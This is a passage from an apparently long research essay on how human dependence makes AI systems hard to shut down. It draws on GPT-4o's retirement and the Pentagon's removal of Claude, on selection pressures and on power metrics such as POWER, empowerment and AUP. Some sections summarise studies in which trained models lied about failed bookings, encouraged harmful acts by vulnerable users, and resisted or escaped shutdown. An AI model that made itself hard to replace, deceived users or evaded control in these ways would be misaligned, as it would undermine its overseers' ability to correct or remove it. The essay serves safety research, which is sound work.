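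Wu's August 2026 study covers a much longer period, August 2025 to March 2026, and includes 61,846 original posts in several languages. Wu defined each category and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, to classify the posts. Besides wanting continued access, the posters discussed changes to GPT-4o while it was still in service, whether its successors were adequate, and whether OpenAI had decided fairly. Wu concludes that a newer version of a model does not necessarily replace the old one for users.

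Both studies looked only at people who posted under a slogan calling for the model to be kept, so neither can show how common such dependence was among ChatGPT's users. The posts in Lai's study came from just 381 accounts. Posts also can't show whether the model's behaviour was aimed at keeping its users. A model with that goal might be warm and flattering, but so might one trained on users' choices between pairs of answers, as GPT-4o was.

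It is just as hard to tell how much the protest influenced the company. Altman credited users' feedback when he restored the model, but OpenAI could also see cancellation and usage figures that neither researcher had. If cancellations were rising, the hashtag may have mattered little. The louder and better organised campaign of early 2026 failed, which suggests that protest alone was not decisive.

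### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Claude was the first advanced AI model that the US military approved for classified networks. By early 2026 it was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir runs. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* reports that on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also barred military contractors from using its products.

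Hegseth's stated reason was close to the view that dependence is power. He wrote that American forces would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). He objected to Anthropic's power, and nobody suggested that Claude had sought any. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

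Before the order, Anthropic complained that two of the Pentagon's threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the company was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security (quoted in Defense One, 2026). A system can be both risky and essential, in which case h and k are both high, though the complaint may still be a good legal argument.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining its users would take much longer. Operators would also have to reorganise the data they fed into the model and check that its replacement worked as expected, Defense One's sources said. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, because people had used Claude's coding tool to write many of Maven's prompts and workflows.

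*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Military Times, found Pentagon staff resisting the order to replace Claude three weeks after it was given. Some were "slow-rolling" the replacement while building new workflows with Claude. An official said that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and that some had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. The head of one security contractor estimated that approving a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. At another federal agency, the chief information officer planned to delay the phase-out in the hope that the two sides would settle first.

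An internal Pentagon memo of 6 March, described in Mint's *‘Extraordinary circumstances’*, had also allowed units to apply to keep Claude for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists", provided they submitted a plan for limiting the risk. Such a rule makes dependence on a system a formal reason to keep it, and gives a unit that wants an exemption little reason to develop an alternative.

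The US went to war with Iran the day after the order, and the military kept using Claude in its operations there. On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that he also said Maven had moved "months ago". But the BBC's sources said that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September and that it was embedded in Maven, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Those sources were mostly anonymous, and Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition. On either account, the Pentagon missed its deadline. On 5 October, 220 days after the order and 39 days after the deadline, it announced that it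 had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed that such systems are "not just plug and play". The court case may also explain the delay, because officials who thought that Anthropic might win had a reason to wait even if replacing Claude was simple. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a California judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, six months after the order, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, so the removal could still be temporary.

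The warnings about 12 to 18 months also proved too pessimistic, at least for the project as a whole. People who like a system may overestimate how hard it is to replace, and a department at war can speed up an approval that would normally take a year. Michael said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". If he was right, most of the difficulty came from making the switch and would be temporary.

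### Delay and prevention

Neither system proved too costly to remove. Dependence seems to have delayed the removal of each, and the dispatch example can show when it would only cause a delay. So far in the example, the manager could either switch the AI off after a warning or leave it on. The manager could also keep it running for six months while the company recruits dispatchers and converts its records, then switch it off when k has fallen from 8 back to 2.

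The annual figures here are illustrative and in millions of dollars. Suppose this preparation takes six months whether or not the AI is running, and costs nothing itself. Over those six months, keeping the AI on costs the company h/2 in expected harm, while shutting it down immediately costs 8/2 = 4, so waiting is better if h is below 8. After the six months, switching the AI off is worthwhile if h is above 2.

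| Expected harm (h) | If the company never prepares | If the company starts preparing after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | AI stays on | AI stays on |
| 2 to 8 | AI stays on | AI runs for six more months, then stops |
| Above 8 | AI stops at once | AI stops at once |

Six in ten warnings fall in the middle row. For these, dependence prevents the AI's removal unless the company prepares, in which case it only delays it. The average expected harm in that row is 5, so the AI does 2.5 million dollars of harm while the company prepares. A company that already had a working fallback would have stopped the AI at once and lost 1 million dollars over the same period.

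OpenAI used the delay to make its newer models warmer, and the Pentagon used it to sign contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. But the official who planned to wait for a settlement was not preparing to replace Claude, and Reuters also found contractors wondering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. If the two sides had settled in the summer, the delay would have been enough to prevent Claude's removal.

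### Who decided and who depended

In the dispatch example, the company that decides on the shutdown also pays for it, whereas in both of these cases the people who decided were mostly not the ones who depended on the system.

| | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | OpenAI | The President and the Defense Secretary |
| Who depended on it | Paying users | Analysts, developers and contractors |
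| What replaced it | Newer OpenAI models | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Time from first decision to removal | 190 days | 220 days |

OpenAI stood to lose subscriptions and goodwill, but its users suffered the grief and disrupted routines. Hegseth did not have to redo work in Excel himself. Palantir had to rebuild software, and other contractors had 180 days to certify that they no longer used Anthropic's products. Contractors that still rely on those products for government work risk breaching their contracts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars.

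A decision-maker who bears only part of k will switch a system off more readily than one who bears all of it, so these cases probably understate how well dependence protects a system whose operator bears all of k. The people who depended on the systems still had some influence. ChatGPT's users could cancel their subscriptions and complain in public. The Pentagon's staff had more direct influence because they had to carry out the removal, and some of them took their time.

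Both organisations also replaced one AI model with another rather than going without AI, and rivals were competing for the work. The two cases therefore provide little evidence about operators that depend on having some AI system.

### Stopping a system because it is dangerous

The cases are weak evidence of what would happen if an AI system had to be stopped for safety. OpenAI's public reasons for retiring GPT-4o were commercial, even if worries about harm also played a part. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's contract terms. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic could influence the model through its training and updates, which is a security concern, but nobody had found Claude doing anything that required an immediate stop. The military would be unlikely to have kept using Claude in a war if its commanders had thought it needed to be stopped immediately.

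In a real emergency, the expected harm would be greater, so an operator should be willing to accept much larger losses to stop the system. But the operator would not have six months to reduce those losses first. If the system was about to do something irreversible, a delay that is tolerable for a flattering chatbot could be as bad as never stopping the system.

Removals are also more likely to become public than decisions to keep a system running. OpenAI announced its decision to millions of users, and the Pentagon's order was front-page news, but an operator that receives a warning, works out what a shutdown would cost and leaves the system on has nothing to announce. The two completed removals are therefore weak evidence of how often dependence prevents one. To measure this, researchers would need records of the warnings that operators did not act on and the costs they considered at the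 time, which few organisations would want to publish.

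## Whether training can select for dependence without intent

An AI system can become hard to replace without aiming to be, if the process that determines which systems stay in use happens to favour those that are hard to replace. GPT-4o may be an example, since OpenAI trained it partly on users' choices between answers and then found it hard to withdraw. Users liking a system is not enough for this kind of selection, because the difficulty of replacing the system must also affect some signal that influences which behaviours, versions or products survive.

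### Three routes

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent as the main selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Gradient descent adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score in training. Developers and users also exert selection pressure by discarding systems that perform badly after release, and this could matter more in future. Developers and users see different things, so it helps to consider them separately.

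Training itself can select for dependence only if a system's score rises as the system becomes harder to replace. A developer choosing between finished versions can select for it only by looking at something this difficulty affects, such as whether the customers who tried each version kept it. The market can select for dependence without anyone looking at such evidence, because products that are too hard for customers to leave stay in use. The trait then spreads if the products in use today influence which ones companies build or buy later.

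The market can also select among product lines rather than individual models. The dispatch AI is expensive to replace mostly because the freight company no longer has its dispatchers and its records have been converted, and neither is part of the model. If the supplier ships a new version that reads the same records, the old version disappears, but the product line survives and the company is just as dependent as before.

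### What a short training episode can register

Reinforcement learning usually proceeds in episodes, in which the model attempts a task and a person or program scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the simplest methods, the push towards an action is proportional to R − b, where R is the episode's score and b is the average. The shutdown cost k can affect this push only by affecting R.

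Suppose the dispatch AI learns its job from simulated working days. On one day it assigns the trucks and records its reasons, and on another it makes the same assignments but records nothing. If the score counts only deliveries, both days score the same, so training favours neither. The missing records will make the AI much harder to replace, but the company won't try to replace it until months after the episode has ended, and nobody goes back to change the score.

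Training can still raise k as a by-product. If writing records takes time and the score rewards speed, training will favour an AI that writes no records, even though the score does not measure k.

A model can learn a lot of bad behaviour from very short episodes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models, now several generations old, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in conversations of one or two exchanges. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users rated the model poorly when it admitted this, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter the worst conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

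In another task, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, yet the model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving the others sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Williams and colleagues measured how models exploit feedback, not whether users became dependent. The vulnerable users' profiles described people who were already gullible or too reliant on the chatbot, so dependence was only a starting condition. They also tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but this was too unstable to produce much more harm than training over one or two. Even ten exchanges would probably be too few to show what users would lose if the chatbot disappeared.

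Short-term ratings can favour a trait that causes attachment later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. The gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session.

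Participants' sadness when conversations ended grew over the same month, and it was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person developed this pattern. The relationship-seeking versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health, so it is hard to explain the attachment by benefits to the participants.

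A developer who trained on ratings from first sessions would favour a style that later makes people attached, even though the ratings don't measure attachment. A moderately warm version of the model scored highest on both engagement and attachment. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest that training on brief interactions might explain the rise, but companies may also have wanted friendlier products.

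The trial measured how a warm style affects people's attachment to an AI. It does not show that training produces such a style, because the researchers set the warmth themselves. Participants also reported relying slightly more on the relationship-seeking versions, by 2.7 points. To measure dependence as N − S, researchers would have to compare people who had lost the AI some time ago with similar people who had never used it.

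### Signals that outlast an episode

By the time a customer decides whether to renew a contract, the cost of leaving can affect the decision. The freight company will be more willing to renew when k is 8 than when it is 2. But k also includes the part of that cost that comes from usefulness, so the company would be just as reluctant to give up the improved dispatch AI that created no dependence. A developer who trained for renewals would reward usefulness and dependence at the same rate and would tend to get more of whichever was easier to produce.

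Renewals are also hard to train on, because each customer makes few of them and it is difficult to tell which of the system's actions led to a renewal. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handled the same problem in its recommender system, which chooses images to show people. The company wanted users to keep coming back, so it looked for behaviour within a single session that predicted this. It built about a thousand candidate predictors from 174 basic measures of activity. It then tested how well they predicted which people who used the site at most one day a week would soon use it at least three days a week.

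Saving images and following one image to related ones were among the best predictors, but skimming many topics was a poor sign once the analysis controlled for how much people had seen. Pinterest now rewards its ranking models for producing some of the predictive behaviour, and in live tests this increased both engagement and retention. Both measure how much people use Pinterest, and somebody who visits more often might still lose very little if it closed.

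The same method could lead training to reward dependence without anyone intending it. Suppose the dispatch AI's supplier searched a thousand features of its installations for predictors of renewal and found that the share of records in the AI's own format was among the strongest. If the supplier rewarded that feature, k would begin to affect the score for a single working day. The engineers might take a high share as a sign that customers were making full use of the product.

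Live comparisons between versions are another possible signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed fifteen versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Reinforcement learning scored single replies, mainly by predicting the preferences of trained annotators. Meta then gave each new version to randomly chosen users for seven days and compared it with the current one. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased both how regularly and how much people used the characters, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

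Meta also built models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, but decided not to use them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. People tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or saying good night, so a model trained on that signal could learn to flatter. Meta used the predictions only to help select example replies for an earlier stage of training.

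Meta's comparisons measured use, which could also reflect dependence on the current version. Users attached to that version would use its replacement less, putting new versions at a disadvantage. The company would then tend to keep the old version or choose new ones that resembled it. Nearly all of Meta's new versions did better than the old ones, so any such disadvantage must have been smaller than the improvements.

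Long tasks whose funding comes up for review would make the score depend directly on k, the shutdown cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a training episode lasts up to five quarters, with a review after each of the first four, and that a warning precedes every review. An agent with a shutdown cost of 8 survives each review with probability 0.8 and completes 3.36 quarters of work on average. An agent with a shutdown cost of 2 survives each with probability 0.2 and completes 1.25. If the score counts total deliveries, the first agent scores 2.7 times as much for the same quarterly performance. If the episode ended before the first review, the two agents would score the same.

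Developers could remove this signal by comparing deliveries only between runs of equal length, as in the proposal to train agents that have no preference about how long they run. Otherwise, the more realistic developers make long training tasks, the more likely they are to reward agents for being hard to replace.

### Four reviews

In the market, selection can work without a score. Suppose two variants of the dispatch AI do equally good work, but one keeps readable records and the other keeps none. Operators review every installation after a warning. The variant without records survives a review with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, as in the original example. At first, 1,000 of 100,000 installations run the variant without records. The table shows the expected numbers, which are again illustrative.

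| Reviews so far | Installations without records | Installations with records | Share without records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 800 | 19,800 | 4% |
| 2 | 640 | 3,960 | 14% |
| 3 | 512 | 792 | 39% |
| 4 | 410 | 158 | 72% |

Each review multiplies the ratio of the first variant to the second by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so four reviews multiply it by 256. A rare variant becomes the most common one, even though neither variant aims at anything and the operators decide sensibly every time.

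The table also shows a weakness in the example, because only 568 of the original 100,000 installations remain. The variant without records would take over the market only if operators filled the vacancies by copying the surviving systems. If they instead bought new systems from the original mix, 1% of them without records, the variant's share would be only 2.7% after four reviews and would never rise above 3.9%.

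The change happens faster when warnings are more frequent. If only one review in ten followed a warning and every system passed the others, it would take about 88 reviews to reach 72%, even if operators copied the survivors. With annual reviews, that would be about 88 years.

The example also assumes that buyers don't care about records. The variant that keeps records would maintain its share if each of its surviving installations led to four times as many new ones as each installation of the other variant. That is a large difference, but buyers have some reason to prefer the variant with records, because a company with readable records can expect to earn more after a warning. Companies that depend heavily on their AI may also go out of business more often, which would end their installations.

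### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection of this kind will shape AI systems in general. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet all three. Later systems can resemble earlier ones without being copied from them, because developers reuse designs and training data that worked, and companies imitate their competitors' successful products.

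He then describes traits that would spread, including usefulness, the mere appearance of usefulness, and self-preservation. He illustrates self-preservation with two AIs, one that is simple to deactivate and another so tightly integrated into daily operations that deactivating it is inconvenient or difficult. People are much more likely to deactivate the first, so the second persists. He adds that an AI could improve its odds of survival by making its operators rely on it for their "wellbeing, success, or basic needs", so that deactivating it would have drastic consequences.

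His argument doesn't require the system to have a plan, although that remark sounds like a description of one. As in his overview with Mazeika and Woodside, he calls a system selfish because of the effects of its behaviour, not its intentions. A parasitic fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it, has no intentions towards the ant. Similarly, the variant without records is selfish in his sense, even if nobody could find anything like a wish to survive in it.

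Hendrycks rests the argument on the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In one common form, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w Δz]/w̄.

In this equation, z is the trait, w is the number of successors each individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second measures how successors differ from the individuals they come from. In the example, z is 1 for an installation without records and 0 for one with them, and an installation that survives a review counts as its own successor. At the first review, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.00594 and w̄ is 0.206. No installation's z changes, so the second term is zero, and the share of installations without records rises by 0.00594 / 0.206 ≈ 0.029, from 1% to 3.9%.

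The first term shows that lasting a long time is different from leaving successors. One freight company might keep its dispatch AI for ten years because it can't afford to switch. That has no effect on other companies' systems unless the supplier uses the income to expand or a rival copies the design. Hendrycks's example of the two AIs shows that hard-to-remove systems persist, but not that they multiply.

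The history of web browsers suggests that being hard to leave gives a product an advantage, but not always enough of one to make up for better rivals. Some websites required Internet Explorer, and Microsoft prevented users from removing it. Yet it became slow and incompatible with newer websites, people switched to other browsers, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022.

### Selection when AI systems depend on people

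Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study dependence in the other direction, asking whether AI systems that need people will evolve to help them. In their model, a lineage is a family of AI systems that can all fail together because they share an underlying model and infrastructure. Each system either gives up a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people or uses all of them to spread itself. In each generation, the whole lineage fails with probability p, and its systems then need people to restore them.

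Helping people costs a lineage growth in normal times, but it can work like insurance if people prefer to restore the systems that helped them. Let s be the probability that people restore a helpful system and 1 − s the probability that they restore an unhelpful one. If the systems can't restore themselves and people give them no other rewards, selection favours a lineage in which the share of helpful behaviour is

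f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1),

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1. The formula applies when s is above 1/2. With p = 0.05, c = 0.10 and people who always choose correctly, f* is 0.5. If s falls to 0.8, f* falls to about 0.18, and it reaches 0 when s is about 0.74.

Lo and Zhao don't model people's dependence on AI, but it would plausibly affect which systems engineers restore. Suppose the service is keeping readable records, and an outage stops every dispatch AI at once. A company with readable records can manage for a while, but a company without them needs its AI back immediately. If engineers restored both kinds of system equally often, s would be 1/2, and keeping records would bring no advantage after an outage to offset its disadvantage in normal times. If they gave priority to the customers in the most trouble, s would be below 1/2, which the model does not allow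 for. The share of systems that keep records would then fall both in normal times and after an outage.

In the model, the incentive to help can also disappear as AI systems become more independent. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, selection favours no helpful behaviour, however well people choose, once the systems' own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of what people can provide. Lo and Zhao present such thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the inputs.

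Selection in the simulations is often slow. Starting from the population that human control had left, AI systems took 600 to 2,200 rounds of training and deployment to come close to the behaviour that selection favoured. At the fastest assumed rate of four rounds a year, that is at least 150 years. Selection for dependence could be much quicker if being hard to replace quadrupled a system's chance of survival, as in the four reviews. If the advantage were small, developers would redesign their systems many times before selection had much effect.

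### Breeding AI systems on purpose

One reply to Hendrycks is that AI development is more like breeding animals than like life in the wild. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), citing work by Boudry and Friederich, argues that a desire for domination is typical of organisms that had to compete for resources. People select AI systems for usefulness, which will probably produce systems that slavishly please their users. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also notes that, at least at first, people will decide which systems receive computing power and therefore which lines of descent grow.

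This argument is a good reply to the fear that natural selection will produce AI systems that want to dominate people. It is a weaker reply to the concern about dependence, because an obedient system can be as hard to replace as a rebellious one. A chatbot may even become hard to replace by pleasing its users, as the trial of relationship-seeking models suggests. Breeders can also spread a trait they never wanted if it is inherited along with one they did.

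However, developers who know about the trait can select against it. In the four-review example, suppose the supplier finds some of the installations without records that survive the first review and makes them start keeping records. It would have to convert about 74% of these survivors to hold the share of installations without records at 1%. This correction appears in the second term of the Price equation, which covers changes between a system and its successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* warns that AI systems will determine those changes as they take over the design of their successors. People may then still choose which systems to keep, but have less say over how each generation differs from the last.

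Selecting against dependence also requires a test that is hard to game. Lo and Zhao consider people who restrict the spread of AI systems they judge unhelpful. A system can respond by really helping, by only looking helpful, or by spreading outside people's control. In their numerical example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, looking helpful by 15%, and escaping control by 20%, and people misjudge one system in ten. Selection then favours real help only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. Below that range, systems that ignore people grow faster than helpful ones. Above it, systems that only look helpful grow faster, because they escape the penalty while people sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake.

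A supplier that rewarded its dispatch AI for writing more documentation might get thousands of pages that no dispatcher could use. Filtering had a similar effect in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, when it replaced an obvious lie with advice against booking.

A test in which somebody else takes over the work would be harder to fake. Developers could train one copy of a coding agent for speed alone, and another for both speed and how quickly a stranger can continue its unfinished work. They could then give both agents' half-finished projects to programmers and rival agents who had never seen them. If the first agent's projects took longer to pick up, training for speed would have increased dependence as a by-product, and the extra hours would measure the increase. The studies of simulated feedback, relationship-seeking chatbots, Meta's characters and Pinterest's recommendations did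 not make this comparison. Including the successor's time in the score would also bring that time into the training episode, where training could reduce it.

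## Whether measures of an AI's power register dependence

Developers who want training to limit an AI system's power need a number that rises with that power, and researchers have proposed several. POWER measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Empowerment is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about what happens later. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a training penalty for actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

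The worry about systems that people cannot remove appeared early. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a thesis that brings together the work on POWER and AUP, opens with two ways of losing control of the future. In one, AI systems plan and collude against people. In the other, thousands of narrow systems compete for people's attention and money and become "difficult or impossible to uproot".

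To compute each measure for the dispatch AI, suppose it chooses one of eight long-term plans for the company's trucks, each leading to a different lasting outcome. The company then receives a warning. With probability q it leaves the AI running, and the chosen outcome follows. With probability 1 − q it switches the AI off, and the AI has no further influence on anything. As before, q is k/10, so it is 0.2 when the shutdown cost is 2 and 0.8 when it is 8. (All results for the dispatch AI are illustrative.)

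### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives every state of the world a number. V*(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from state s onwards if it pursued R perfectly. Reward that arrives t steps later counts for γᵗ as much, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. POWER is an average over possible goals:

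POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total reward over all future steps into an average per step.

Suppose each outcome's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent that can choose among n lasting outcomes takes the best one, and the best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). That is 1/2 for a single outcome, such as being off, and 2/3 for two, which are the values that Turner and colleagues give in a small example of their own. For eight outcomes it is 8/9. The dispatch AI gets the best of eight if it survives the warning and the reward of the off state if it doesn't, so

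POWER = 8q/9 + (1 − q)/2.

This rises from 0.58 when k is 2 to 0.81 when k is 8. The discount makes no difference here, because the outcome begins at the next step and lasts from then on.

The rise depends on the AI being able to choose between lasting outcomes. If it could bring about only one, its POWER would be 0.5 at every level of k. A bridge that a town can't do without is in that position, which fits the intuition that the bridge has no power over the town.

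POWER also depends on which goals go into the average, as Turner and colleagues point out. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* describes an AI whose only goal is to be switched off. If the off state has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, this AI's POWER is 1 − q, which falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as the company comes to depend on it. By this measure, dependence makes the AI less powerful. Thorstad objects to theorems about what agents will do because counting possible goals tells us little about the goals training produces. This objection matters less when POWER only describes what an agent could do.

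### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment is an attempt to measure preparedness without naming a goal, by treating the world as a communication channel. The agent's action A is the message sent, and the state S that it can observe later is the message received. The mutual information I(A; S) is how much, on average, someone who saw S would learn about A. Empowerment is the highest value this can reach over all the ways in which the agent might choose its actions:

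empowerment = max I(A; S).

In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach, so eight outcomes give 3 bits. The warning makes the channel from the AI's choice to the outcome unreliable. With probability q, the outcome reveals which plan the AI chose. Otherwise the AI is off and the outcome reveals nothing. The information that gets through is q × H(A), where H(A) is the uncertainty about the AI's choice beforehand. H(A) reaches its maximum of 3 bits when all eight plans are equally likely. The dispatch AI's empowerment is therefore 3q, which rises from 0.6 bits to 2.4 as q rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

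This figure describes what the AI could do. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call it potential empowerment. They distinguish it from effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual behaviour carries. If the dispatch AI follows the same plan every time, H(A) is 0, and its effective empowerment is 0 at any level of k. Someone who monitored only its behaviour would notice nothing until it began to act differently, and by then the company would be reluctant to switch it off.

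The number of bits is also a poor guide to how much is at stake. The formula gives 3q whether the eight outcomes are eight colours for the trucks or include the company's ruin. Ji and colleagues prove a related limit. When the number of states is finite and the possible goals are spread evenly in every direction, high potential empowerment guarantees an agent some ability to adapt to a goal it learns later. This guarantee does not hold in continuous environments, where an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and gain almost nothing from it.

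### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed AUP for agents whose designers have given them a faulty goal. The designers can correct the goal later, but that is no use if the agent has meanwhile wrecked the equipment or escaped correction. So the agent has its task reward R and also a list of auxiliary goals, which need not include the goal the designers should have chosen. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward for auxiliary goal i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty adds up how far an action changes each of these values:

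penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)/scale(s).

Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the units the designers used for the auxiliary goals. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose the dispatch AI has a single auxiliary goal, staying on, and receives a reward of 1 for each period in which it runs. The discount factor is 0.9, and only one warning ever arrives, next period. The AI receives 1 now and, if it survives the warning, a further 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If it survives with probability q, the value of staying on is 1 + 9q, which is 2.8 when k is 2 and 8.2 when k is 8. If the AI can move the records into its own format only now, and the move raises k from 2 to 8, the penalty for moving them is 8.2 − 2.8 = 5.4.

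Dividing this by the scale of 2.8 gives 1.93. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the move reduces the AI's reward by 1.29, so it would adopt the new format only if faster planning added more reward than that. The division also gives early steps towards dependence a larger penalty than late ones. The scaled penalty is 0.32 for raising k from 2 to 3, and 0.12 for raising it from 7 to 8. This is useful because the early steps also reduce the value of the off-switch the most.

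AUP penalises both gains and losses in an agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues had a good reason for this, because avoiding shutdown increases that ability, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. But AUP therefore also penalises an AI for undoing dependence. Once k is 8, converting the records back into ordinary files would lower the value of staying on from 8.2 to 2.8, and the unscaled penalty would again be 5.4. An operator that wanted its AI to undo the dependence would have to suspend the penalty for that job or give the AI enough reward to outweigh it.

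### Leaving the operator out of the model

All these results depend on letting q rise with k. If the modeller fixed q at 0.5, moving the records would leave POWER at 0.69 and empowerment at 1.5 bits, and the AUP penalty for the move would be 0.

Several published models of shutdown contain no operator who weighs the cost. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* uses a set of "safe states" that the agent enters through its own actions. That paper focuses on resistance to shutdown partly on the assumption that an AI that seeks power in other ways, but doesn't resist shutdown, would do only limited damage because people would shut it down as soon as they noticed. In the dispatch example, this means assuming that q is close to 0, but at k = 8 the company would notice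 the harm and leave the AI running four times out of five.

Nayebi gives his AI a separate objective for preserving access to its off-switch, which takes priority over its task. This objective compares the chance that the switch would work if pressed before and after each action. Moving the records doesn't change that chance. But Nayebi leaves open which auxiliary goals his version of AUP uses, so a designer could include "still running after the next warning".

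A count of what an AI can do directly will miss dependence for a similar reason. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, define a language-model agent's power as the set of tools available to it, and train another model to withhold tools that could lead to unsafe states. Withholding tools may well prevent an agent from disabling a firewall, their example, but the dispatch AI has the same tools at k = 8 as at k = 2. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, infer agents' empowerment from logs of their actions. They acknowledge that their estimate does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, which includes dependence.

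The model can include the operator. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates a person's empowerment when a robot is also acting by averaging over what the robot might do and treating the result as part of the environment. The calculation of 3q bits reverses the roles by treating the manager's decision as part of the AI's environment, but it assumes that the manager follows a fixed rule. A real manager who saw the AI's leeway growing might hire a dispatcher. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent definition of empowerment does not extend directly to several agents who interact.

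### Looking too short a time ahead

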